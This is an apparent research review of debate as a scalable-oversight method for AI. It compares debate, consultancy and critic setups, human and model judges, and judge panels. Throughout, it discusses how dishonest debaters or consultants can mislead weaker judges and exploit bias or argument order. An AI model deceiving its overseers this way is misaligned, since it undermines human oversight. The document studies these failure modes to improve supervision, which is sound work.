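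In 2024, Kenton and colleagues made the first broad comparison of debate with direct question answering, with models as judges. They used nine tasks, each with 128 questions that had two candidate answers. In three of the tasks, the judge could not see a text that the debaters could: the QuALITY stories, a set of Wikipedia articles, and, in a version of GPQA, an expert's explanation of the answer.

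The judge saw the whole problem in five tasks, which covered ordinary GPQA, general academic knowledge, popular misconceptions, school mathematics and formal logic. On the mathematics task, the judge chose between two short programs, one of which computed the wrong answer. On the logic task, it chose between a valid chain of reasoning and a copy in which "is" and "is not" had been swapped. The ninth task added images, which the judge and debaters could all see.

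Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated for three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. For each turn, the model wrote four drafts and picked the one it rated most persuasive. The four judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The table compares their accuracy after a debate with their accuracy when answering alone.

| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
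|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The image task, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, also showed no clear difference (p = 0.11). On the tasks with hidden texts, every judge did best when it read the text itself.

The researchers consider the two middle rows the most informative. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger debater to learn from. The middle rows show one small benefit and one inconclusive result. With so many comparisons, a single p-value of 0.037 could easily be due to chance.

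Changing the setup hardly helped. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, and choosing among four drafts made the debaters more persuasive but did not clearly improve the verdicts. Asking the judge to reason step by step either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weaker judges then followed their own reasoning and ignored the debaters', which was better. More capable debaters led to more accurate verdicts when a text was hidden from the judge, but there was little sign of this when the judge could see everything.

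The judge's mistakes suggest that the debaters could often find the flaw in an argument, but the judge couldn't make use of it. The researchers read 12 debates on the logic task that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The causes were more varied in 12 wrong verdicts on the misconceptions task. Six of the questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had chosen a reading that suited its answer.

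### When the debater chooses its side

Kenton and colleagues also wanted to know what happens when a model argues for the answer it believes. They asked the debater model each question directly and then looked at the existing debate transcripts in which it had argued for the answer it gave. In *open debate*, the debater arguing for that answer is the protagonist, and the other debater has to oppose it.

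When nothing was hidden from the judges, they were about equally accurate after open debate and open consultancy. When texts were hidden from them, they were more accurate after open consultancy. But consultants were about as convincing when wrong as when right, while judges in open debate rejected many more of the wrong answers than judges in open consultancy did, and somewhat more of the right ones. Average accuracy doesn't show this difference, which would matter if the verdicts were used as rewards in training.

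### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested newer models on 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, all with answers a program can check. One copy of a model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy, the critic, studies it and declares whether it agrees. Both then write two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge accepts or rejects the solution. The paper compares this debate with open consultancy, which has no critic.

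The last column of the table shows how many points debate added to the judge's macro-F1, compared with consultancy.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
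| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

On the three pairs where debate helped, it did so mostly by reducing the number of wrong solutions the judge accepted. That number fell by 7 to 10 per 100 problems, while the number of right solutions the judge rejected changed by less than 3.

### One pair from unaided answers to verdict

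Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few grids of colored cells along with transformed versions of them. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. For the Gemini pair, the published percentages translate into the following counts out of 120 puzzles:

1. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, solves 15 puzzles alone.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the debater, solves 75 and gets 45 wrong.
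3. Flash sees Pro's answers without any argument and gives the correct verdict on 91. It accepts 16 wrong answers and rejects 13 right ones.
4. Pro explains and defends its answers, with no critic. Flash is now correct on 97. It rejects only one right answer but accepts 22 wrong ones.
5. A second copy of Pro reviews the answers as the critic. It objects to 35 of the 45 wrong answers and to one of the 75 right ones.
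6. Flash reads the answers, the critic's assessments and the later speeches, and is correct on 110. It accepts all 75 right answers and rejects 35 of the wrong ones.

(Pro's answers in step 3 were not all the same as in the other steps, so that comparison is approximate.)

Flash could check answers to many more puzzles than it could solve. Pro's explanations made right answers easier to recognize, but they also made wrong answers more convincing. The critic corrected for this by giving Flash a reason to reject the wrong answers.

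The debates showed which of Pro's answers to trust, though they didn't help it solve more puzzles. Pro was wrong on 45 puzzles overall, but of the 85 answers Flash approved, 75 (88%) were right. By the same calculation, accuracy rose from 61% for all of Opus 4.6's answers to about 76% for the accepted ones. For the larger Qwen debater, it rose from 74% to about 89%, though Qwen's judge would have reached about 80% from the solutions alone.

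In this sense, debate beat the debater alone, but the critic's own assessments were correct on 109 of the 120 puzzles, compared with 110 for Flash. Anyone willing to trust Pro could have asked it to review its own answers and skipped the judge. A judge is useful if the critic might try to mislead it, but these critics had no incentive to mislead it.

### Two conditions

The researchers attribute the difference between the pairs to two conditions: the critic must classify solutions better than the judge does when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. In the table below, the critics' scores are calculated from the paper's counts of their correct and incorrect assessments. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checks before reaching a correct verdict.

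| Debater and judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, shown only the solution | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 67% | 53% |

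The first condition follows almost entirely from arithmetic. A judge who always copied the critic's assessment would get the critic's score, so copying helps only if the critic scores higher than the judge does alone. For the three successful pairs, judges who saw the critic's assessment scored within 3 points of the critic.

In all five pairs, the debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them, but two pairs still gained nothing from debate, so that advantage alone isn't enough. In those two pairs, the judge could already check solutions about as well as the debater could.

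On one programming problem, the larger Qwen pair's judge checked the critic's argument for itself and found an error it had otherwise missed. The task is to build a tree with *n* points so that the sizes of all its branches add up to a given total, or to report that this is impossible. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample inputs and approved the program. In the debate, the critic argued from the true minimum. The judge worked it out again, then tried an input that neither debater had tested, with three points and a total of 3. The smallest total for three points is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program was wrong to accept a total of 3.

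The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection badly. A program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of 0, and the critic named that exact input. The judge wrongly stated in a table that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, and it approved the program with 99% confidence.

### How far to trust the explanation

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the paper acknowledges. Both conditions held on the same three pairs and failed on the same two, so the experiment can't show whether one condition alone would be enough. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability might explain the results equally well. The data on checking come from a single reviewer, Claude Opus, and nobody has compared its classifications with a human's. The two pairs that showed no gain could have had a small one, because the experiment could reliably detect only gains of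 about 3 points or more for gpt-oss and 5 for the smaller Qwen pair.

A follow-up test is more informative because it kept the Qwen3.5-122B debates and changed only the judge, replacing it with a copy of the debater model. When shown only the solution, the new judge scored 0.80, compared with 0.66 for the old one. After a debate, both scored between 0.83 and 0.84. Debate's gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. This fits the first condition well, since the critic has less to add when the judge is closer to it in ability.

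The wording of the judge's instructions also affected the scores. The original prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defense and work through a new example. This sometimes led the smaller Qwen judge to report bugs in correct programs. In one case, it reported that a program would overwrite the end of a list, although the preceding line prevented this. With a simpler prompt, the consultancy score rose by 8 points and debate's gain fell to 7.3 points. About half of the original gain therefore came from the original instructions lowering the consultancy score. But the simpler prompt also lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because that judge then produced more verdicts the software couldn't read.

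There is also evidence that even the successful judges deferred to the critic. In their post about the experiments, Elasky and colleagues report the judge's recall, the share of cases it recognized correctly. For the larger Qwen pair, recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. They conclude that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping", although it had instructions to verify the solution itself. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder problems, where the judge would struggle anyway, so deference may not explain the whole drop. But a judge can work through a program line by line and still adopt the critic's conclusion, so high rates of checking don't prove independent judgment.

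### Why rebuttals added nothing

The researchers also tested leaving out the two rounds of speeches, so that judges saw only the solution and the critic's initial assessment, with its reasons. On the three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict as after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. For the Gemini pair, the speeches raised the estimated cost per puzzle from 13 cents to 49 cents, not counting the original answer.

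One reason is that the critic had already examined the solution carefully before the speeches began, so its best objection was usually in its first message. Debaters also couldn't change sides, and some just repeated themselves. On one puzzle, the critic misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and repeated its claim even after the proposer quoted the row again. On a programming problem, another critic left out a line when tracing the code, and repeated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the omission.

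The speeches did change some verdicts by the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B. They turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but the error rate barely changed.

Rebuttals may be more useful when the critic is careless or when the debaters are under pressure to win. In Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization*, the model wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The researchers then favored the solutions that the judge scored highest and measured how often they were right. Adding a rebuttal round raised accuracy on programming problems and older ARC puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

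The main test used only 28 questions, and the debaters couldn't reason before writing. Critics often listed several supposed flaws before finding a real one, which may have given the rebuttals more to correct. Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round helped in training too, once they had weakened the judge further.

### Mathematics, and an earlier failure

After the first version of the paper, Elasky and colleagues added three pairs on competition mathematics, with more than 700 problems each. Debate beat consultancy on two of the three, which brought the total to five successes in eight. The macro-F1 scores show why the choice of baseline matters:

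| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The gpt-oss judge did better after debate than after consultancy, but only because the consultant had persuaded it to accept wrong answers. It did no better after debate than when it saw only the solution. Only the larger Qwen pair clearly did better with a critic than with the solution alone.

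Mathematics is also an awkward test because the answer key covers only the final answer. In one pilot debate, the proposer reached the right number by assuming without proof that a certain sequence was the best possible, and the critic approved the step.

Earlier results from the same group were mostly negative. In a February 2026 post, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate between smaller models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in only one. In some debates, two proposers each defended their own program. When both GPT-5 programs were wrong, the judge was correct 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% after two separate consultancies. The researchers suggested that when two confident models answer each other's objections, the judge assumes one of them must be right.

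*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* later attributed much of this to faulty tests. A review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks in the original benchmark, which Elasky and Nakasako had only partly repaired. One test required three files in the same folder to have the same name, which is impossible. Both debaters wrote sensible programs and the judge approved them, but the answer key marked the programs as wrong, so the verdict was marked wrong too.

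Debate also did better in only one of the eight conditions on ARC puzzles, whose answers are exact grids, so faulty tests can't be the whole explanation for its poor results. Weak critics are a plausible explanation for the rest.

### An audit to run first

The paper recommends testing a pair of models on a small sample of labeled problems before using debate to supervise them. Its findings suggest the following procedure:

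1. **Check the answer key.** Collect problems like the ones the system will face, with enough wrong solutions among them. Review every case in which a strong critic disagrees with the key.
2. **Measure the judge with the solution only.** Count the right and wrong solutions it accepts and rejects. Try more than one prompt, so that bad instructions don't make this baseline look weak.
3. **Measure the critic on the same solutions.** If it isn't clearly better than the judge, stop. Find a better critic, or use the judge without one.
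4. **Show the judge the critique.** Compare its verdicts with those in step 2, and look separately at the cases in which the critic was wrong. A judge that follows the critic there too is adding little.
5. **Read some of the verdicts.** See whether the judge tried an input or a case that neither debater had supplied, and whether its account of the solution is accurate.
6. **Add rebuttals only if they improve the verdicts.** Otherwise, one critique is cheaper and works as well.

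The audit should include a critic that tries to deceive the judge, because the published experiments used critics that were free to agree. The results also apply only to the models tested. Replacing just the judge can remove most of the benefit, as it did in the Qwen experiment.

Passing the audit shows only that the critic can help the judge on problems people can already check. Someone still has to decide whether harder problems are similar enough for the result to apply to them.

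### Collaboration instead of opposition

If critics can help by agreeing, perhaps the models shouldn't oppose each other at all. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea. Two different models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the *crux*, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or have taken five turns, and a weak judge reads the discussion and answers the question. In the adversarial version, neither model may change its answer.

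The researchers used 620 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and a broader graduate-level test called SuperGPQA. On each of them, exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. These are average accuracies across two pairs of models and two judges:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Adversarial debate | 49.2% |
| Two models advising separately | 57.0% |
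| Collaborative discussion | 62.1% |
| The more accurate of the two models, alone | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate by almost 13 points, but it did slightly worse than always believing the more accurate model. Debate also did worse than having both models advise the judge without either model seeing the other's arguments. The models disagreed on all of these questions, so the figures don't cover cases where both start with the same wrong answer.

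The average also combines very different results from the pairs. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking reached 67.6% by collaborating, a little better than Kimi alone. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 56.5%, compared with 64.4% for Claude alone. On their questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude started with the right answer 63.6% of the time, but the judges were right only about 38% of the time after the discussion. Discussion must often have led the models to agree on the wrong answer.

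The judge had almost no influence on these results. The models came to agree on nearly every question, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Collaboration helped the weakest judges most because they no longer had to decide which model was right. With stronger judges, debate was about 3 to 4 points ahead for the one pair the researchers tested.

Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth, and say that a dishonest model would be a problem for either method. But the two methods would probably fail in different ways. If one model persuades the other to accept a false answer, the judge sees two experts who agree and has little reason to look further. In an adversarial debate, the judge would at least know that the answer was in dispute.

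## Choosing the judge: people or weaker models

The effect of debate on accuracy can depend on the judge. In the nine-task comparison by Kenton and colleagues, on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, debates made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate but made both a much weaker judge and a stronger one less accurate. Debate therefore needs a judge who is helped more by the honest debater than misled by the dishonest one, and it isn't obvious which judges are.

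### The threshold conjecture

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A strong judge can follow an argument they may not have come up with themselves, test it for consistency, and check a fact once an honest debater points to it. Debate makes such a judge more accurate than they would be alone. A weak judge readily accepts whatever supports their existing view and resists evidence against it. Debaters trying to win will exploit these weaknesses, which makes the judge's verdicts worse.

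If this is right, debate should work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. Irving and Askell call the idea "only intuition" and say it could be wrong if a very wide range of judges falls between the two groups, or if the threshold varies so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many. They also didn't know whether people are above or below the threshold.

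Later results don't fit a single threshold very well. In the nine-task comparison, debate hurt the stronger judge, but that judge was the same model as the debaters, so their arguments gave it little new information. In the 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a deliberately weakened judge gained more from an extra round of debate than the standard judge did.

### The same debates, read by people and by eight models

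Carro and colleagues made the most direct comparison between people and models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of claims from reliable sources but didn't have experts check them. The pairs cover ten topics, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. In one pair, the true claim is that a European fusion experiment released a record 59 megajoules of energy, and the false one is that it never sustained a fusion reaction. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with at most 100 words per turn, and each judge chose a claim before and after reading the debate.

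The experiment involved 507 people in five conditions, but the main result comes from the 92 who each judged one debate alone. Carro and colleagues asked people a question about the general topic, such as whether anyone has achieved controlled fusion on Earth. They kept roughly equal numbers of people who were right and people who were wrong, dropping some at random where necessary.

The table gives accuracy before and after the debate. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages, but those aren't enough to do the same calculation for the three small open models at the bottom.

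| Judge | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
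| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | – | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | – | – |

The gains for people (p = .028) and GPT-5.2 (p = .044), as well as Gemma's loss (p < .01), were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's loss was not quite significant (p = .068). The other changes could easily be due to chance.

Consultancy didn't make people more accurate. Among the 80 who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Sonnet's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

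Debate probably improved people's judgments, since many more of them changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. But their accuracy after the debate was a modest 57.6%. With 92 people, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 67%, so they may have done no better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Among those who began with the wrong view of the general topic, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the false claim. People who started out better informed would have had less to gain.

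The evidence that the benefit carries over to related questions is also weak. People who answered a related question after a debate were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly above chance.

Even after its accuracy fell, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 79% of the time, 21 points more often than people, so these figures also don't show that people are better judges than models. The models had probably seen most of these facts in training, so the debate gave them little new information. On these questions, asking Gemini 3 Flash directly would have been far more accurate than a debate judged by a person.

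For at least two of the small open models, the losses came largely from the order of the arguments. Llama chose the true claim 83.3% of the time when the argument for it came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Even an unskilled liar can mislead a judge that favors whichever debater it reads first.

### When changing one's mind pays

The effect of a debate on accuracy depends on where the judge starts as well as on how well it weighs arguments:

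Accuracy after = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

Here *a* is the judge's accuracy before the debate, *h* is the share of its right answers that it abandons, and *c* is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects. Debate raises the judge's accuracy if (1 − a)c is greater than ah.

People and Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned the same share of their right answers, about 10.5%, but people corrected 35% of their wrong answers and Sonnet corrected only 18%. Sonnet was therefore the worse judge of these debates, but it also lost accuracy because it began with almost six right answers for every wrong one. To break even, it would have had to correct wrong answers at almost six times the rate at which it abandoned right ones. If it had started at 41.3% accuracy, as people did, the same two rates would have raised its accuracy to about 47%.

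GPT-5.2 started at almost the same accuracy as Sonnet and became more accurate after the debates, because it corrected 43% of its wrong answers and abandoned only 1% of its right ones. So a judge that knows a lot about the subject can still benefit from debate, as long as it very rarely gives up a correct answer. A poorly informed judge can improve with much less skill.

A judge's knowledge of the subject reduces what a debate can add, while skill at weighing arguments increases it. The threshold conjecture treats the two as a single ability. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debater and judge is moderate. On that view, Sonnet was too close to the debaters, and the small open models were too far below them to evaluate their arguments. This explanation doesn't fit human judges well, since the gap between them and the debaters was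 presumably the largest.

### Judges who already have a view

Irving and Askell worried most about judges with firm beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied such judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o played either both debaters or a lone consultant, and it was given sources to cite. The judges could ask questions over three rounds.

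| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate improved both groups of judges by about 7 points over their own first answers. They report that debate helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 points, but that figure is debate's lead over consultancy. The lead was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made their answers worse. When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge's correct first answer, the judge kept it only 39.5% of the time. The experimenters assigned the consultant's side at random, so the 7-point gain is a better guide to what debate adds.

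Debate also led to better calibrated confidence among judges than consultancy did. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, slightly better than a constant 50%, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is clearly worse.

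Models judged these debates about as well as people did. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 70.7%, compared with 70.1% for people. GPT-4o reached 78.5% when it was told to play a person with a particular background and beliefs, and the debaters knew that persona. Rahman and colleagues see this as a promising way to supervise advanced models, but it may not be reliable. When Carro and colleagues gave their model judges beliefs in a similar way, the judges were close to human accuracy.

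Those planted beliefs also produced something like the amplification that Irving and Askell feared. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 91.4% to 93.4% after the debates when given a true belief, and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when given a false one. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern more strongly, but Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Each model had instructions to answer from its assigned perspective but also to revise its view if the debate gave strong reasons, so some of these differences may reflect which instruction the model followed more closely.

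A judge can also take their view from the model they are reviewing. In *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They first gave a probability for each answer. Then they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The research raised their confidence in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

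In the end they were right 73% to 74% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4 (75%). GPT-4 had also given half of them a list of questions to research to help them check its answer, but the list made no difference overall. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would have helped a layperson find the right answer.

This was not a debate, but a judge in a proposer-critic debate is in a similar position, since they know which answer the model proposed. Recchia and colleagues included a very short debate in a pilot with 192 people and GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who chatted with it and 73% for those who also saw one argument for each answer. The short debates may have undone some of the harm from chatting, but they didn't beat the model alone.

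Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 experiment by Sam Bowman's group in which people working with a model beat both the model and unaided people. On the general-knowledge questions, people did best when they hadn't talked to the model. They may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy works well while people know things the model doesn't, but it gives them no way to notice the model's mistakes on anything else.

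Judges may also respond to how an argument sounds. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical style moved 369 human judges by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it, whether that side was right or wrong.

### Asking how sure the judge is

The easiest remedy is to ask judges how confident they are and act only on the verdicts they are sure of. This works to some extent for people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, judges who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 74.0% of the time when they put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Raising the cutoff to 85 brought accuracy only to 75.0% and kept just 27.6% of the verdicts. Even the surest judges were therefore overconfident, but confidence ratings could help decide which questions need a second look.

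A judge's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. People became much more confident after talking to a consultant, but no more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4, when it had a planted false belief, was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Gemma was the worst case. In one condition, its confidence stayed near 94 while its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 28.4%. A confidence cutoff that works for people can't simply be reused for a model.

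### Several judges

Irving and Askell point out that adding judges can help or hurt. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote amplifies the individual judges' tendency to be right or wrong. If seven independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 71% of the time. If they are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 29% of the time.

Independence is the harder condition. If *k* judges make correlated errors, with an average correlation of *ρ* between any two of them, their votes carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

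Effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

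Using different models as judges doesn't eliminate shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten model judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and some shared errors remained after changes to the model family, prompt style or training seed. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten three-member juries of its five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, at three times the cost. Juries whose members discussed their answers never beat their strongest member alone. None of these panels judged debates, but models that make the same errors on other tasks probably share some errors in debates too.

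People may make more varied mistakes. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had already judged debates individually into 72 groups of three, each of which had read the same debate. The majority was right in 31 groups (43.1%) before the debate and 45 (62.5%) after it. Weighting each vote by confidence raised these to 33 groups (45.8%) and 47 (65.3%). The 65.3% is the highest accuracy people reached under any method in the paper, but weighting added only two groups, both before and after the debate, so the gain is weak evidence for weighted votes.

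Voting itself improves accuracy by about as much as the jury theorem predicts. In the experiments that supplied these groups, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time.

Discussion helped less than voting. When small groups of people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before, 62.2% after), though their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Other people discussed the debate with two models, one prompted to hold the right view of the topic and the other to hold the wrong view. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

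Discussion could worsen the performance of model panels. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus dropped from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority switched sides 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. The pressure to agree could override a correct minority, which is a good reason to collect votes before judges see one another's views.

Panels that mixed different models did better than panels of a single model. After discussion, accuracy in panels of seven rose from 58.3% to 64.3% when the models were mixed, but went from 50.9% to 48.1% when all seven were Sonnet. Judges in the mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. Carro and colleagues didn't test simple voting in mixed panels. They found no significant benefit from having seven judges instead of three.

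All of these model judges had planted beliefs, and in half the panels, most members had the false one. The panels therefore test what happens when judges share a mistake, which majority voting alone cannot correct. In three-member panels where most judges had the false belief, the majority vote was right 12% of the time both before and after the debate.

It also seems plausible that mixed panels are harder for a debater to exploit, since a trick that fools one judge may not fool another. But Carro and colleagues' debaters hadn't trained against their judges, and they argued for fixed claims instead of looking for the ones a panel was most likely to get wrong.

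### Selecting and training judges

Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", people who are unusually good at judging debates. Their example was the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Brief training in probability improved people's forecasts even a year or two later, and putting the best forecasters in teams made their forecasts better still.

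Researchers can select good judges by testing candidates on questions with known answers. But debate is meant for questions without known answers, so the judges' skill has to carry over to those. Irving and Askell note that expertise in one subject often doesn't carry over to others, though the ability to evaluate arguments might. For example, someone who judges debates about stories well may not judge debates about computer code well.

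Khan and colleagues trained and tested their human judges, who were right far more often than Carro and colleagues' judges. But Khan and colleagues' judges also read verified quotations from a hidden story, so the difference can't be attributed to training. Individual judges differed less in accuracy after debates than after consultancies, which suggests that it may matter less who judges when the judge hears both sides.

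Judges also learn from experience. Although Michael and colleagues told their judges only to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct, the judges came to rule strongly against any debater they caught in an obvious lie. This norm makes lying riskier, but it can also penalize the debater defending the correct answer for one careless statement.

More detailed instructions are easy to write but may not help. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they give a verdict. They point to similar checklists for courtroom judges, but they haven't tested the idea in debates. In the first wave of Recchia and colleagues' experiment, participants who received a list of research questions did slightly worse than those who didn't, perhaps because they worked through the list mechanically instead of thinking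 about the answer.

Model judges are easier to train in large numbers than human judges. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested judge models against debaters of different strengths on questions about popular misconceptions. Its results suggest that a model specialized in oversight may remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters. Arnesen and colleagues trained a calibrated judge of this kind. However, a judge trained on one set of debaters may not remain effective when debaters continue to train against it.

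## Discussion among models without a judge

Researchers also use the word "debate" for a practice with no judge. Several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and the majority's final answer becomes the group's. This is usually called *multi-agent debate*, though "discussion" describes it better, since no copy has to defend a fixed side. Its aim is a more accurate answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes it from judged debate, whose purpose is oversight.

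Results on discussion are weak evidence about judged debate, and vice versa. In a discussion, all the models normally try to answer correctly and may change their minds, and researchers measure whether the group is right more often than one model alone. Judged debate tests whether a weaker judge can spot a false answer that one side may have to defend. A group could reach the right answer through arguments that no weaker judge could follow. On the hidden stories, debate helped judges a great deal even though the debaters learned nothing from each other. Discussion also offers no protection against a model that misleads people on purpose, because its copies could all give the same false answer.

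### The original procedure

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the best-known version, using GPT-3.5:

1. Three copies of the model answer the question independently.
2. Each copy reads the other copies' answers and reasoning, with an instruction to use them as advice and give an updated answer.
3. The copies repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
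4. By then they usually agree. If they don't, the majority answer counts.

One problem described a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy guessed the number of rubies by trial and error and got a total of 225 gems. Another calculated that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. After reading both solutions, the first copy corrected the number of rubies but got the emeralds wrong, and answered 560. In the next round, it also answered 595.

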